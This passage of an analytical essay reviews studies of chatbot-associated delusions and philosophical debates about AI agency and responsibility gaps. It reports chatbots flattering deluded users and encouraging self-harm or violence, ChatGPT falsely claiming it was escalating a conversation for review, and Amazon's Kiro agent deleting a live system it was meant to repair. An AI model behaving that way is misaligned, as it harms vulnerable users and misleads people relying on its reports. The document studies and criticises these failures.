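In the reported cases, the user and the chatbot each build on the other's last message. For example, a woman asks whether a pattern she has noticed in prime numbers is new. The chatbot calls it promising and mentions that some encryption relies on primes. She asks whether her pattern could break a code, and the chatbot assumes the pattern holds and sketches how. A few hundred messages later, she is sure she has found a threat to the world's banks, though nobody outside the conversation has checked the pattern.

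Over nearly a month of conversation with ChatGPT in 2025, Allan Brooks came to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the world's fate was in his hands. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed the transcript, which is longer than the seven Harry Potter books combined. When Brooks realised that his beliefs were false, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT falsely replied that it was escalating the conversation for review.

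Longreads' *Why You're More Likely to Develop AI Psychosis* (2026) mentions a woman who was treated for psychosis at a San Francisco hospital despite having no history of it. Hers was the first case of AI-associated psychosis reported in a peer-reviewed journal.

### The chat logs of 19 users

The most detailed evidence comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Most of the messages came from chats with GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew a flattering update to that model in April 2025.

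After reading samples of the logs, the researchers drew up 28 codes for user and chatbot behaviour. An AI model then scored how well each code fitted each message, using the three previous messages as context. On a test set of 560 messages, it matched the majority of three human raters 77.9% of the time. Two researchers checked every message that the AI had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of 133 for violent ones, so the AI's unchecked figures are approximate.

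Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Chatbots implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages and attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5%. Some form of sycophancy appeared in more than 70% of chatbot messages according to one passage of the paper, and more than 80% according to another.

When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. It responded worse to violent thoughts, discouraging violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraging it in 33.3%, though the paper's text also gives 17% for encouragement.

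*Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026), a Futurism report, quotes Moore as saying that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals. The study covers a huge number of messages but only 19 users, and it cannot show how common the problem is. Many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. This selection would have produced 19 deluded users out of 19 whether the problem affects one user in a thousand or one in ten million.

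The sample cannot show what caused the delusions either, because it has no comparison group. Chatbots flatter ordinary users too. If 70% of the replies to people planning holidays are also sycophantic, the same rate in these logs would not explain why these people became deluded. The researchers also had no formal diagnoses and little information about the rest of the participants' lives.

### Whether the chatbot leads or follows

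Radio and television have long supplied the content of delusions without necessarily causing them. A man who believes a newsreader is sending him secret messages might have fixated on something else if he had no television. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used the logs of the same 19 users to test whether chatbots do more than supply the content of delusions.

Their statistical model estimates how likely each message is to endorse a delusion, given the delusional messages before it. Each earlier delusional message raises that likelihood, but its effect fades from turn to turn. The model includes the influence that users and chatbots have on each other and on their own later messages. When the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user, the model fitted the logs significantly worse.

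Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer. The largest effect overall was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. On average, this effect would raise a 10% chance of a delusional message to 25%, while the chatbot's effect on the user would raise a 10% chance to 14%. A chatbot that has endorsed a delusion therefore tends to keep endorsing it, which repeatedly exposes the user to it.

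This is evidence of a feedback loop, but not proof. A week without sleep could make a user's messages more delusional and also change what the chatbot says in reply. Labelling errors could also bias the model's results, because the software missed about a fifth of users' delusional messages. If the software missed a delusional message but flagged the chatbot's reply echoing it, the reply would appear to predict the user's next delusional message even if it had no influence. An experiment could settle the question, but Mehta and colleagues point out that inducing delusions in people would be unethical.

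### How true facts can mislead a rational user

A person need not reason badly to be led astray by a chatbot that picks agreeable evidence. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, demonstrate this with a simulated user who wonders whether vaccines are dangerous. In the simulation they are safe, but she starts out at 50%. Each round has four steps:

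1. She voices an opinion. The more strongly she believes something, the more likely she is to say it.
2. The chatbot finds two relevant facts.
3. It tells her one of them.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, on the assumption that the chatbot picked the fact at random.

Each fact is only weak evidence. Because vaccines are safe, a fact has a 60% chance of being reassuring and a 40% chance of being alarming, such as a report of a severe allergic reaction. If vaccines were dangerous, these chances would be the other way round. Say she voices her doubts and the chatbot tells her about an allergic reaction. Her new belief that vaccines are dangerous is

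(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

This would be the right conclusion if the chatbot had picked the fact at random. But she gives the fact too much weight, because a chatbot that looks for a true fact to support her doubts will find one 64% of the time. It fails only when both facts are reassuring (0.6 × 0.6 = 36%).

She is also now more likely to voice doubts in the next round, which sends the chatbot looking for alarming facts again. When she says instead that vaccines are safe, it tells her something alarming only if both facts are alarming, which happens 16% of the time. For a chatbot that always picks an agreeable true fact when it can, these numbers give:

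| Alarming facts in a row | Her belief that vaccines are dangerous | Chance that the next fact is alarming |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% |
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 2 | 69% | 49% |
| 3 | 77% | 53% |
| 12 | 99% | 64% |

If the chatbot were impartial, the last column would stay at 40%, and later facts would usually bring her back to the truth. With the agreeable chatbot, three alarming facts in a row are enough to make further confirmation more likely than correction.

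Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of chatbot sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of a false belief. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations with a chatbot designed to always agree with the user and able to invent facts. Restricting the chatbot to true facts made this outcome less common but did not eliminate it.

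Warning users had a similar result. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and tried to judge how sycophantic it was, were misled much less often. But a moderately sycophantic chatbot still misled them more often than an impartial one. A chatbot that selected true facts misled them more often than one that invented facts, probably because the selection was harder to detect.

Chandra and colleagues argue that if an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, it is unsurprising that people are too. However, their simulated user has no other source of information, while a real one can ask a pharmacist or close the app. Real users may also discount flattery, as Conlon and Schwardmann's participants seemed to do with economic advice. The model shows that sycophancy can be enough to mislead someone who relies on a chatbot alone, but not how often this happens. The result is therefore most relevant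 to people who have few others to talk to.

### Hallucinating with AI

People usually say a chatbot "hallucinates" when it states a falsehood. In *Hallucinating with AI* (2025; published in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2026), the philosopher Lucy Osler argues that people can also hallucinate *with* AI. She thinks the usual description overlooks the user's part in the process.

The argument starts from the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can take place partly in the tools a person uses. The standard example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps addresses in a notebook. He relies on the notebook as other people rely on memory, so on this view it is part of his memory. Osler imagines an Otto who uses a chatbot instead. If the chatbot lists an invented museum among his favourite places, and he "remembers" going there, the mistake is in his remembering as well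 as in the chatbot's reply.

Osler focuses more on errors that begin with the user. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion chatbot that he was an assassin and planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and it responded with approval and encouragement. After his arrest, a mental health assessment found that he had psychosis. Unlike a notebook, which could only have stored his plan, the chatbot also appeared to share his view of himself. People often check what is real by seeing whether others agree, as when someone asks a partner whether they can hear a ringing noise too. A chatbot can seem to offer this check while basing its replies on the user's own account.

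In Osler's account, the fault lies in the joint process between person and chatbot, and this does not require chatbots to have perceptions or beliefs. Readers who doubt that minds extend into notebooks can still accept that a chatbot may help someone elaborate a delusion. But the theory does not establish how much difference the chatbot made, since Chail might have planned the same attack with a diary. Osler speculates that the chatbot's approval helped lead Chail to act on his belief, which many people with delusions never do.

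If Osler is right, checking facts will not be enough. Software can find out that a museum does not exist, but it cannot easily tell whether a user's mother is hiding an inheritance. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep chatbots agreeable. According to Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows*, users complained when GPT-5 was less sycophantic than its predecessor, and OpenAI said it would make the model "warmer and friendlier".

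### The label "AI psychosis"

Psychiatrists are wary of the popular term "AI psychosis", which sounds like a diagnosis and implies that AI is the cause. Hudon and Stip (2025) use it only as a descriptive label and do not propose a new disorder. The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin prefers "AI-associated delusions", according to a news report that Slashdot reposted. His phrase leaves open whether AI could produce delusions in someone who was not already vulnerable to them, which many researchers think unlikely. Moore and colleagues write of "AI delusions" because the term names a symptom rather than a diagnosis.

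Even if only vulnerable people are affected, a chatbot could do serious harm. Many people have an odd belief that never disrupts their lives. Mehta and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could turn such a belief into a clinical problem by making the person more certain of it and more preoccupied with it.

### Getting a chatbot to stop affirming delusions

Researchers can simulate a deluded user to test chatbot safeguards without endangering anyone. In one such test, Grok and Gemini encouraged the user's delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model discouraged them, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*.

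The longer a chatbot accepts a user's delusional beliefs, the less likely it may be to start challenging them. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) scored how often models intervened for the user's safety. After a model had accepted the user's premises for at least four turns in a row, the average score was 0.24 in conversations about delusions, compared with 0.60 in conversations about ordinary distress. This fits Mehta and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's earlier messages strongly influence its later ones.

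In October 2026, Georgia Tech researchers reported a simulation in which a simple instruction reduced the number of replies that affirmed delusions. Such an instruction would be easy to add, but its effect may not last. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) found in small tests that telling a model to be honest made it challenge a simulated user, but that it went back to affirming the delusion within a few turns. The model accurately criticised the same claims when it was shown them outside the conversation, so it had the necessary knowledge.

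Simulations are an imperfect guide to real use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that ChatGPT behaved very differently in its ordinary chat interface than in the developer interface that most automated tests use. Simulated users also have no beliefs to change. Fewer affirming replies would probably be an improvement, but contradicting a delusion often fails to weaken it, so researchers still need to find out which replies help real people.

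### Estimates of affected users and the lawsuits

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people. Many of them would have been ill without chatbots, so the figure does not measure harm from ChatGPT. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project, a support group, had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spiralling. That count includes only cases that came to the group's attention. No one knows how many people chatbots have made more deluded, and Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised data that would help researchers estimate the number.

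Courts may have to decide what caused the harm in individual cases before researchers can say whether chatbots cause such harm in general. In November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included delusions, addiction and suicide. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports another suit, in which a California man with bipolar disorder says that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits on 16 October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Not all the cases involve delusions. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death.

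These claims are allegations, and the October suits are at an early stage. The plaintiffs may have better records than Kaley had in her case against Meta and YouTube, because a chat log preserves the chatbot's exact words. OpenAI could still argue that the person would have become ill anyway, which the log alone cannot prove or disprove.

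## Information ethics and moral accountability without intention

Courts and moral philosophers usually start by asking what the person who acted knew or intended. This works poorly for effects that nobody intended. The philosopher Luciano Floridi's theory, information ethics, starts with whoever or whatever is affected. If a teenager sleeps four hours a night because of a video app, she is worse off whatever the app's engineers intended. Under this theory, that is a bad outcome even before we ask who caused it.

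Brey (2008) describes information ethics as "patient-oriented", where a "patient" is philosophers' term for the receiver of an action. The theory counts an unusually wide range of things as patients. In *Information Ethics*, a set of replies to critics, Floridi (2008) defends the view that everything that exists has some minimal value of its own, though other considerations can easily outweigh it. The argument about AI systems does not need this claim, because the people who use these systems are patients on any theory.

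### When a program counts as an agent

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) contains the core of the argument. It starts from the idea of a level of abstraction, the set of observable features used to describe a system. A car's owner may look at whether it has an alarm, a mechanic may look at the state of its engine, and an economist may look at its resale value. All three descriptions can be accurate, though each omits what the others include.

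Floridi and Sanders call a system an agent, at a given level of abstraction, if it meets three criteria:

1. Interactivity: the system and its surroundings act on each other.
2. Autonomy: the system can change its own state without something outside prompting the change.
3. Adaptability: experience can change the rules by which the system changes state.

A video recommender can meet all three conditions for agency. It responds to what people watch, retrains overnight without waiting for a viewer to do anything, and chooses videos by different rules the next day. A feed that always puts the newest post first is not an agent, because its rule never changes.

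The answer can depend on the level of abstraction, as Floridi and Sanders show with a machine that Donald Michie built from matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it can face, and the coloured beads in each box stand for possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random and plays that move. After a loss, the operator removes the beads that were played. After a draw, the operator adds one duplicate of each bead played, and after a win, three. With these changes, the machine eventually stops losing.

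Someone who watches a single game sees no learning, so at that level the machine is not adaptable. Over a long tournament, an observer sees it improve and can call it an agent. Someone who can also look inside the boxes sees a fixed rule for adding and removing beads, and at that level the machine is no longer an agent. Similarly, a recommender may be an agent to its viewers but not to the engineers who can inspect its code.

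### Accountability without blame

Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if it can cause good or harm. They imagine two agents, H and W, that look after hospital patients, take in new information and revise their methods. H kills a patient, and W cures one. One agent is a human and the other is a program, but a reader can't tell which from the description. They argue that if the human is a moral agent at this level of abstraction, so is the program.

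They judge such an agent by a threshold:

f(observations) ≤ tolerance

Here f turns what people can observe about the agent into a number, and the agent is good as long as that number stays within the tolerance. For an email filter, f could be the percentage of messages that it misfiles. People have to choose the tolerance, because the formula doesn't determine which one is right. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, hostile political posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw on X. The ranking program would be a good agent with a tolerance of 15% but a bad one with a tolerance of 5%.

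The verdict also depends on which observations go into f. The flattering update to GPT-4o did well in OpenAI's automated release tests, none of which measured sycophancy. A level of abstraction that included sycophancy could have produced the opposite verdict on the same model. The method is useful in practice because it makes people state what they are measuring and how much of it they will accept.

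Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for an effect if it is the source of that effect and the effect is good or bad. It is responsible, and so deserves praise or blame, only if it also had the relevant intentions. Oedipus was accountable for killing his father but not responsible, because he had tried to avoid it. A search dog that finds a lost child is accountable for a good effect, even if the dog thinks it is playing a game.

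When a program is accountable for harm, people should correct it instead of blaming it. Floridi and Sanders suggest three measures of increasing severity: modifying the program, disconnecting it, and deleting it without a backup. They compare this to raising a river's banks, which prevents floods without punishing the river. OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o update in a similar way, changing the model's instructions and then restoring the previous version. It did not have to decide whether the model had meant to flatter anyone.

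### The dispute over moral agency

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, accepts that computers matter morally but denies that they are moral agents. On the traditional account that Johnson defends, behaviour counts as action only if it meets five conditions:

1. The agent has mental states, such as beliefs and desires, including an intention to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly.
3. The mental states cause this behaviour.
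4. The behaviour has an effect.
5. The effect falls on someone or something that it can help or harm.

Johnson thinks computers can satisfy the last four conditions, if the third covers any internal state that directs the behaviour. A recommender's internal calculations cause a video to appear, which can keep a child awake. But the recommender has no mental states, and so no intention. It also differs from a natural hazard such as a storm, because people made it for a purpose. Johnson therefore calls computers moral entities and wants moral evaluation to cover the designer, the machine and the user together.

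One objection to the method itself is that a level of abstraction containing only the recommender and the child leaves out the manager who told the engineers to increase viewing time. Johnson argues that levels which separate a machine from the people who design and use it are irrelevant to whether it is a moral agent. Johnson and Miller (2008) go further in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, rejecting descriptions that detach computers from the people who make and deploy them.

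Floridi gave a partial answer in replying to a different critic, Bernd Carsten Stahl. He writes that nobody may choose a level of abstraction at whim, because each serves a purpose and can serve it well or badly. A child can use his father's shoes as ships, but seeing them that way doesn't help anyone cross the Atlantic. This answers the charge that any description is as good as any other, and it also helps Johnson's case. Describing the program may be enough to stop a recommender from keeping children awake, but a description that leaves out the manager is poorly suited to deciding who should have prevented it.

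Himma (2009) argues in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* that moral agency requires consciousness, because a moral agent must be properly accountable, and praise and punishment make sense only for something that can experience them. Floridi and Sanders reply to objections of this kind that nobody can directly observe another agent's mental states, even a human's. In their view, mental states become relevant later, when judging whether an agent deserves blame.

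The disagreement is partly about terminology. Himma's "accountable" is close to what Floridi and Sanders call "responsible", and all three agree that it would be absurd to scold a program. But Floridi and Sanders' reply about mental states is weak, because the difficulty of observing intentions does not show that moral agency is possible without them. People routinely infer one another's intentions, and courts do so from evidence such as internal memos.

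In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) use the method of abstraction to argue against its inventors. They ask whether an agent that rewrites its own program could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. They picture the agent's rules as a table and hold the designer fully responsible for the agent's behaviour if the agent cannot alter the table. They conclude that the designer keeps a strong moral responsibility even if the agent can alter every entry. This seems right for recommenders. The engineers at the Chinese video app may not have known that the system would learn about viewers' taste for celebrities from sleep reminders, but they had built it to learn from whatever people watched.

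Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026) reach a similar verdict in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*. They credit Floridi with drawing moral attention to intelligent technologies, but argue that his three criteria describe how a system functions and leave out what makes something a moral agent. A system that screens job applicants may meet all three and seriously affect people's lives. In their view it still only "behaves", because it cannot understand its conduct in terms of justice or harm. They also argue that moral agency should not depend on the level of abstraction someone has chosen.

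The critics have the stronger argument about the term "moral agent", which usually implies an ability to understand that an action is wrong. Brey (2014) lists this ability as a standard feature of moral agents and proposes calling artefacts "moral factors" instead. Floridi and Sanders could accept that label with little change to their position, because people could still treat a program as a source of harm and correct it without first finding someone to blame.

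Floridi and Sanders would find it harder to defend their claim that the theory lets people stop searching for a responsible human every time something goes wrong. A company facing a lawsuit could use that claim to avoid blame. In his later work, Floridi holds all the humans involved responsible.

### Harm from many negligible acts

Floridi (2012), in *Distributed Morality in an Information Society*, asks whether many actions that are morally neutral, or nearly so, can add up to something good or bad. He compares this to distributed knowledge. If Ann knows only that either the car is in the garage or Jill has taken it, and Ben knows only that it is not in the garage, neither knows where the car is, but together they have enough information to work out that Jill has it.

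Floridi argues that most actions have effects too small to matter morally, or effects that cancel each other out. These effects matter only when enough of them combine to cross a threshold. Most of his examples are of good outcomes. One British bank offered a credit card that gave 25p to a charity for every £100 the customer spent, plus a payment for each new account. Spending £100 on groceries is not an act of generosity, but the bank's cards linked to Oxfam raised £3 million for the charity between 1994 and 2007.

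Trivial actions can also add up to harm. One angry reply to a politician usually matters little. But if a million people reply, and the ranking program treats replies as a sign of interest, the politician's angriest posts may reach people who would not otherwise have seen them. Someone whose contribution is wrong in itself, such as a threat, is to blame in the ordinary way. It is harder to assign blame for the harm when every contribution is trivial.

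Floridi wants policies that combine potentially good actions and keep potentially harmful ones apart. He uses "infraethics" for the background of expectations, practices and tools that makes good behaviour easier, such as trust and transparency. He compares it to good pipes, which improve the flow of water but not its quality. A feed's scoring formula seems to fit this description. It can spread a charity appeal as efficiently as an insult, and changing how many points a reply earns can determine which spreads further.

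### The rule of faultless responsibility

Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, explains why ordinary ethics struggles with such cases. If Alice intends to do one thing and Bob intends to do another, and the two together cause a third, it does not follow that either intended the third. A theory that holds people responsible only for what they intended will therefore find nobody responsible for it. Floridi proposes a procedure that does not mention intention:

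1. Identify the good or bad outcome.
2. Identify the network of agents that caused it.
3. By default, hold every agent in the network equally and fully responsible.
4. Correct the outcome.
5. Repeat until the outcome is satisfactory.

The default can be overridden. An agent that shows it had no part in the interactions bears no responsibility, and others may bear less than full responsibility.

The procedure borrows from three fields. Back-propagation comes from machine learning, where engineers use it to train neural networks, programs made of many connected units. They run an input through the network, measure the error E in the output, and then work backwards to adjust the strength, or weight w, of each connection:

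new w = w − η · ∂E/∂w

Here ∂E/∂w is how fast the error grows as the weight increases, and η sets the size of the adjustment. Floridi treats a society as a network of this kind. Actions pass forwards through it and produce an outcome, and responsibility for the outcome passes backwards to everyone who contributed. Laws, incentives and social pressure then serve as the adjustments.

In law, strict liability makes people pay for some kinds of damage, such as damage caused by their animals or by defective products they made, without proof that they were careless or meant harm. Kaley's lawyers, by contrast, had to prove that Meta and YouTube had been negligent. Floridi borrows the idea of responsibility without fault from strict liability, but he means moral responsibility, which need not lead to legal responsibility.

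In logic, a fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A public announcement can create common knowledge. Floridi argues that if all the members of a network know that they will all be held accountable for a bad outcome, they are likely to restrain themselves and each other, which may prevent the outcome.

Two Dutch court cases show the rule and its exception. Dutch law allowed two cyclists to ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the Dutch Supreme Court held all three cyclists in one group fully responsible, including the two who had been riding legally before the third joined them, because any of them could easily have ended the violation. In a 1931 case, a fourth boat had moored beside three others on a river where the limit was three. The court held only the fourth responsible, because moving would have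 been much harder for the others.

The comparison with back-propagation is only approximate. Suppose two connections carry signals of 3 and 1 to an output that is too high. Back-propagation will reduce the first weight three times as much as the second and will not change a connection that carried no signal, whereas Floridi's default treats all contributors alike. He suggests refining this by making responsibility proportional to an agent's ability to avoid the outcome, which would be closer to back-propagation.

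### The rule applied to a ranked feed

A hypothetical social media platform has 10 million users. Its feed ranks posts by predicted engagement and gives a reply much more weight than a like, as Facebook's did after 2018. The procedure starts by identifying a bad outcome. In this example, an experiment shows that the feed makes users feel two points colder towards the other political party on a 100-point scale. In reality, this step might be the hardest, because the main experiments on feeds have conflicting results on whether feeds change people's politics.

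Next comes the network. It includes the engineers, their managers, the advertisers, the people who post, the users who click or reply, and the ranking program. An engineer who maintains the payroll system can show that she was not involved. The default then makes everyone else fully responsible, so a user who sent one angry reply is as responsible as the chief executive. To correct the outcome, each would have to do something different:

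| Contributor | Contribution | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Gave replies a high weight | Lower the weight, and test for hostility before each release |
| Managers | Judged the feed by engagement | Add a limit on hostility, and accept some loss of engagement |
| Advertisers | Paid for attention of any kind | Ask for evidence about the feed's effects, and spend elsewhere if it is bad |
| People who post | Wrote what attracted replies | Write fewer attacks, even if fewer people respond |
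| Users who click or reply | Supplied the data | Stop replying in anger, or switch to a chronological feed |
| Ranking program | Moved posts that would attract replies up the feed | None by itself; engineers must retrain it or turn it off |

Finally, the platform repeats the experiment. If users are still one point colder, everyone has to make further changes.

The ranking program meets the three criteria for an agent, so under the rule it is as responsible as anyone else. But unlike the other agents, it cannot respond to common knowledge of the rule. Engineers can only restrain it by including a penalty for harm in its objective. In the earlier example of Facebook's points system, the photo of a dog scored 100 and the post attacking immigrants scored 420. If engineers subtracted 350 points for hostility, the attack would score 70 and rank below the photo. The program would then favour calmer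 posts, but the decision to change it would be entirely human. This supports Johnson's view that a description of the program should not leave out its makers.

The human contributors differ greatly in how much they can change. A user who stops posting angry replies removes one person's data out of 10 million, and her own feed may be the only one that noticeably changes. An engineer can alter every feed by editing one number. According to Nikita Bier, one such change at X sharply reduced "ragebait".

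In the Dutch cases, the court's decision depended on how easily each party could put things right. By that test, the engineers and managers resemble the cyclists, and a single user is more like the owner of one of the first three boats. The exceptions would therefore excuse most of the 10 million people whom the default had made responsible. The default is still useful because it requires each of them to explain why they could not have helped, but it does not establish how much anyone should do.

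### Fairness, diffusion and caution

Floridi accepts that it is sometimes unfair to hold people fully responsible for something they neither intended nor could have prevented. He calls such cases tragic and cites the legal philosopher Tony Honoré, who argued that people can be responsible for an outcome simply because they intervened in the world, even when they had bad luck. In less tragic cases, Floridi says, announcing the rule publicly partly makes up for ignoring intention, because people know it in advance. He adds that the purpose is to prevent harm, not to punish anyone.

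This defence works better for cyclists than for users of a feed. A cyclist can count to three, but a user cannot see what her reply did to a stranger's feed, so knowing the rule does not help her obey it. Floridi also acknowledges that some people can object or leave more easily than others. A successful executive can resign over a bad policy, but a junior employee may not be able to afford to.

The meaning of "accountability" has also shifted. In the 2004 paper, it involved no blame, which made it easy to apply to a program. In 2016, Floridi described the agents in a network as morally answerable and open to praise or blame, and in his account of the bicycle case the riders have to pay a fine. Fining people for a harm they did not foresee needs more justification than updating a program.

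Another worry, which Floridi raises himself, is that no one will feel bound by a responsibility that everyone shares. He writes that "distributed" too often turns into "diffused". His solution is to hold each person fully responsible instead of dividing the responsibility among them. If 10 million people divided it equally, each could ignore their ten-millionth. He expects that the more people are responsible, the more likely it is that some of them will call for caution. He also points out that societies already blame chief executives and ministers for mistakes they knew nothing about, and presents his rule as a less crude version of that practice.

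But full responsibility motivates people only if their own actions can change the outcome. Any one of the three cyclists could end the offence by braking, whereas no single user can make a feed less hostile. Each user may therefore reasonably wait for the others, however much of the responsibility she bears. This objection applies less to engineers and managers, who are few enough to watch one another and powerful enough to change the result.

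The rule could even backfire. Floridi concedes that careful people will respond to it more than reckless ones, just as reckless drivers stay safe because most others drive carefully. On a social media platform, the careful people might stop posting. Suppose users write 1,000 political posts a day, of which 50 are hostile. If the calm users become nervous and write half as many, 475 calm posts remain alongside the same 50 hostile ones, and the hostile share rises from 5% to 9.5%.

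Floridi suggests several remedies. Reckless people can still be individually responsible for what they do, incentives can reward reasonable risks, and careful members can put pressure on careless ones. He mentions liability insurance as a model for dealing with the related danger that people will avoid anything new. Most of these remedies depend on knowing who did what and who could have done otherwise, which the default rule was meant to make unnecessary.

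## How responsibility is divided among designers, companies and users

Floridi's rule makes everyone who contributed to a harm responsible by default, whatever they intended. Most people are more selective about blame. If a parcel falls off a courier's van and breaks a window, they want to know whether the courier could have secured it, and whether she knew, or should have known, that the strap was loose. The first question is about control and the second is about knowledge, and most accounts of blame require both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) adds a third condition, that nobody forced the person to act.

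When software learns from its users, its makers have less control over its behaviour and less knowledge of it. A chatbot might therefore harm someone without any person meeting the usual conditions for blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. They disagree about how often such gaps occur, and some think they never do.

### How learning weakens control and knowledge

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from how people assign blame for ordinary products. If someone uses a candle properly and still burns down the house, the owner is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Matthias attributes the difference to instructions, written or implied, which give owners control of a product by telling them what it will do. A manufacturer that cannot predict its product's behaviour cannot give owners control in this way.

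In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The system learns by trial and error, so it has to make some mistakes, and the manufacturer could not have predicted this one. As the system learns, its programmer has less influence over it, and its users and surroundings have more. Matthias concludes that blaming the manufacturer would be unjust. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

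A chatbot trained on people's ratings fits this description well. When it tells a man he was right to skip a friend's wedding, nobody at the company wrote that sentence, but training made it likely, partly because earlier users had liked similar ones.

A company may be able to predict how often its chatbot will take the user's side, even if it cannot predict a particular reply. Similarly, a drug company cannot tell which patient will have a seizure, but if it knows that one in a hundred will, it can warn doctors or withdraw the drug. Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge too quickly, on the grounds that knowing 97% of lifts run almost perfectly does not guarantee against errors. He partly concedes the point in a footnote, which says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. Nearly two decades later, The Irish Times (2023)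 reported Matthias as saying that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

### Many hands

Even when people control every decision, it can be hard to tell whose decision caused a harm. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of "many hands" and listed it among four barriers to accountability in computing. The others were treating errors as inevitable "bugs", blaming the computer, and letting software companies own their products without accepting liability for them.

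*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which Nissenbaum wrote with Cooper, Laufer and a third co-author, updates the list for machine learning. It describes a process in which one group chooses the data and the task, another chooses the type of model, and developers then train many versions and pick the one with the best score. Others monitor its performance after release. A small company may also build its product on a general-purpose model that a large company trained. Bias can enter at an early stage and grow at a later one.

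The old excuse about bugs has also become more plausible. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. Its developers can say each mistake is expected, since no such program is perfect. If accuracy falls sharply, they can call that a bug as well, even if their own careless testing caused it.

Many people contributed to OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, which combined several separate changes. Those who added the thumbs-up signal could say that other signals should have limited its effect, and the testers could say that nobody had asked them to measure flattery.

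Such replies make blame harder to assign, but they do not show that nobody deserves it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, illustrates this with the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the ship was unstable to begin with. It was hard to work out how much blame each person deserved, but several people were responsible, whereas in a true responsibility gap nobody would be. Cooper and colleagues similarly regard tracing a harm through shared software as a solvable technical problem.

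### Blaming the computer

Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet helps cause the death but has no intentions. Floridi and Sanders would let people call a program accountable without blaming it, but when people say "the algorithm did it" in ordinary speech, they tend to stop looking for a person who is responsible.

Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that the word "autonomous" also draws attention away from the people responsible for a system. Engineers use it for a system that can carry out a task without a prompt at every step. Philosophers who follow Kant use it for a being that can act on moral principles it has considered and accepted. A company that attributes a failure to "autonomous behaviour" uses the word in the engineering sense but benefits from the Kantian one. This seemingly complete explanation leaves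 out the people who chose the system's objective, gave it permissions and released it.

Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and awarded the passenger C$812.

Another of Medsker and Virmani's examples supports their argument less well. In December 2025, Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, deleted and rebuilt a live system it was supposed to repair, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. So Amazon did blame a person, although Medsker and Virmani think it chose the wrong one, since the engineer could not interrupt the deletion. They borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who absorbs the blame for an automated system, as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

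Medsker and Virmani offer cases but do not measure whether the word changes whom people blame. Their advice is still sound for reinforcement. Saying that Facebook's algorithm promoted posts that provoked arguments is accurate but incomplete, because the company's staff had decided how many points each comment earned.

### Four gaps instead of one

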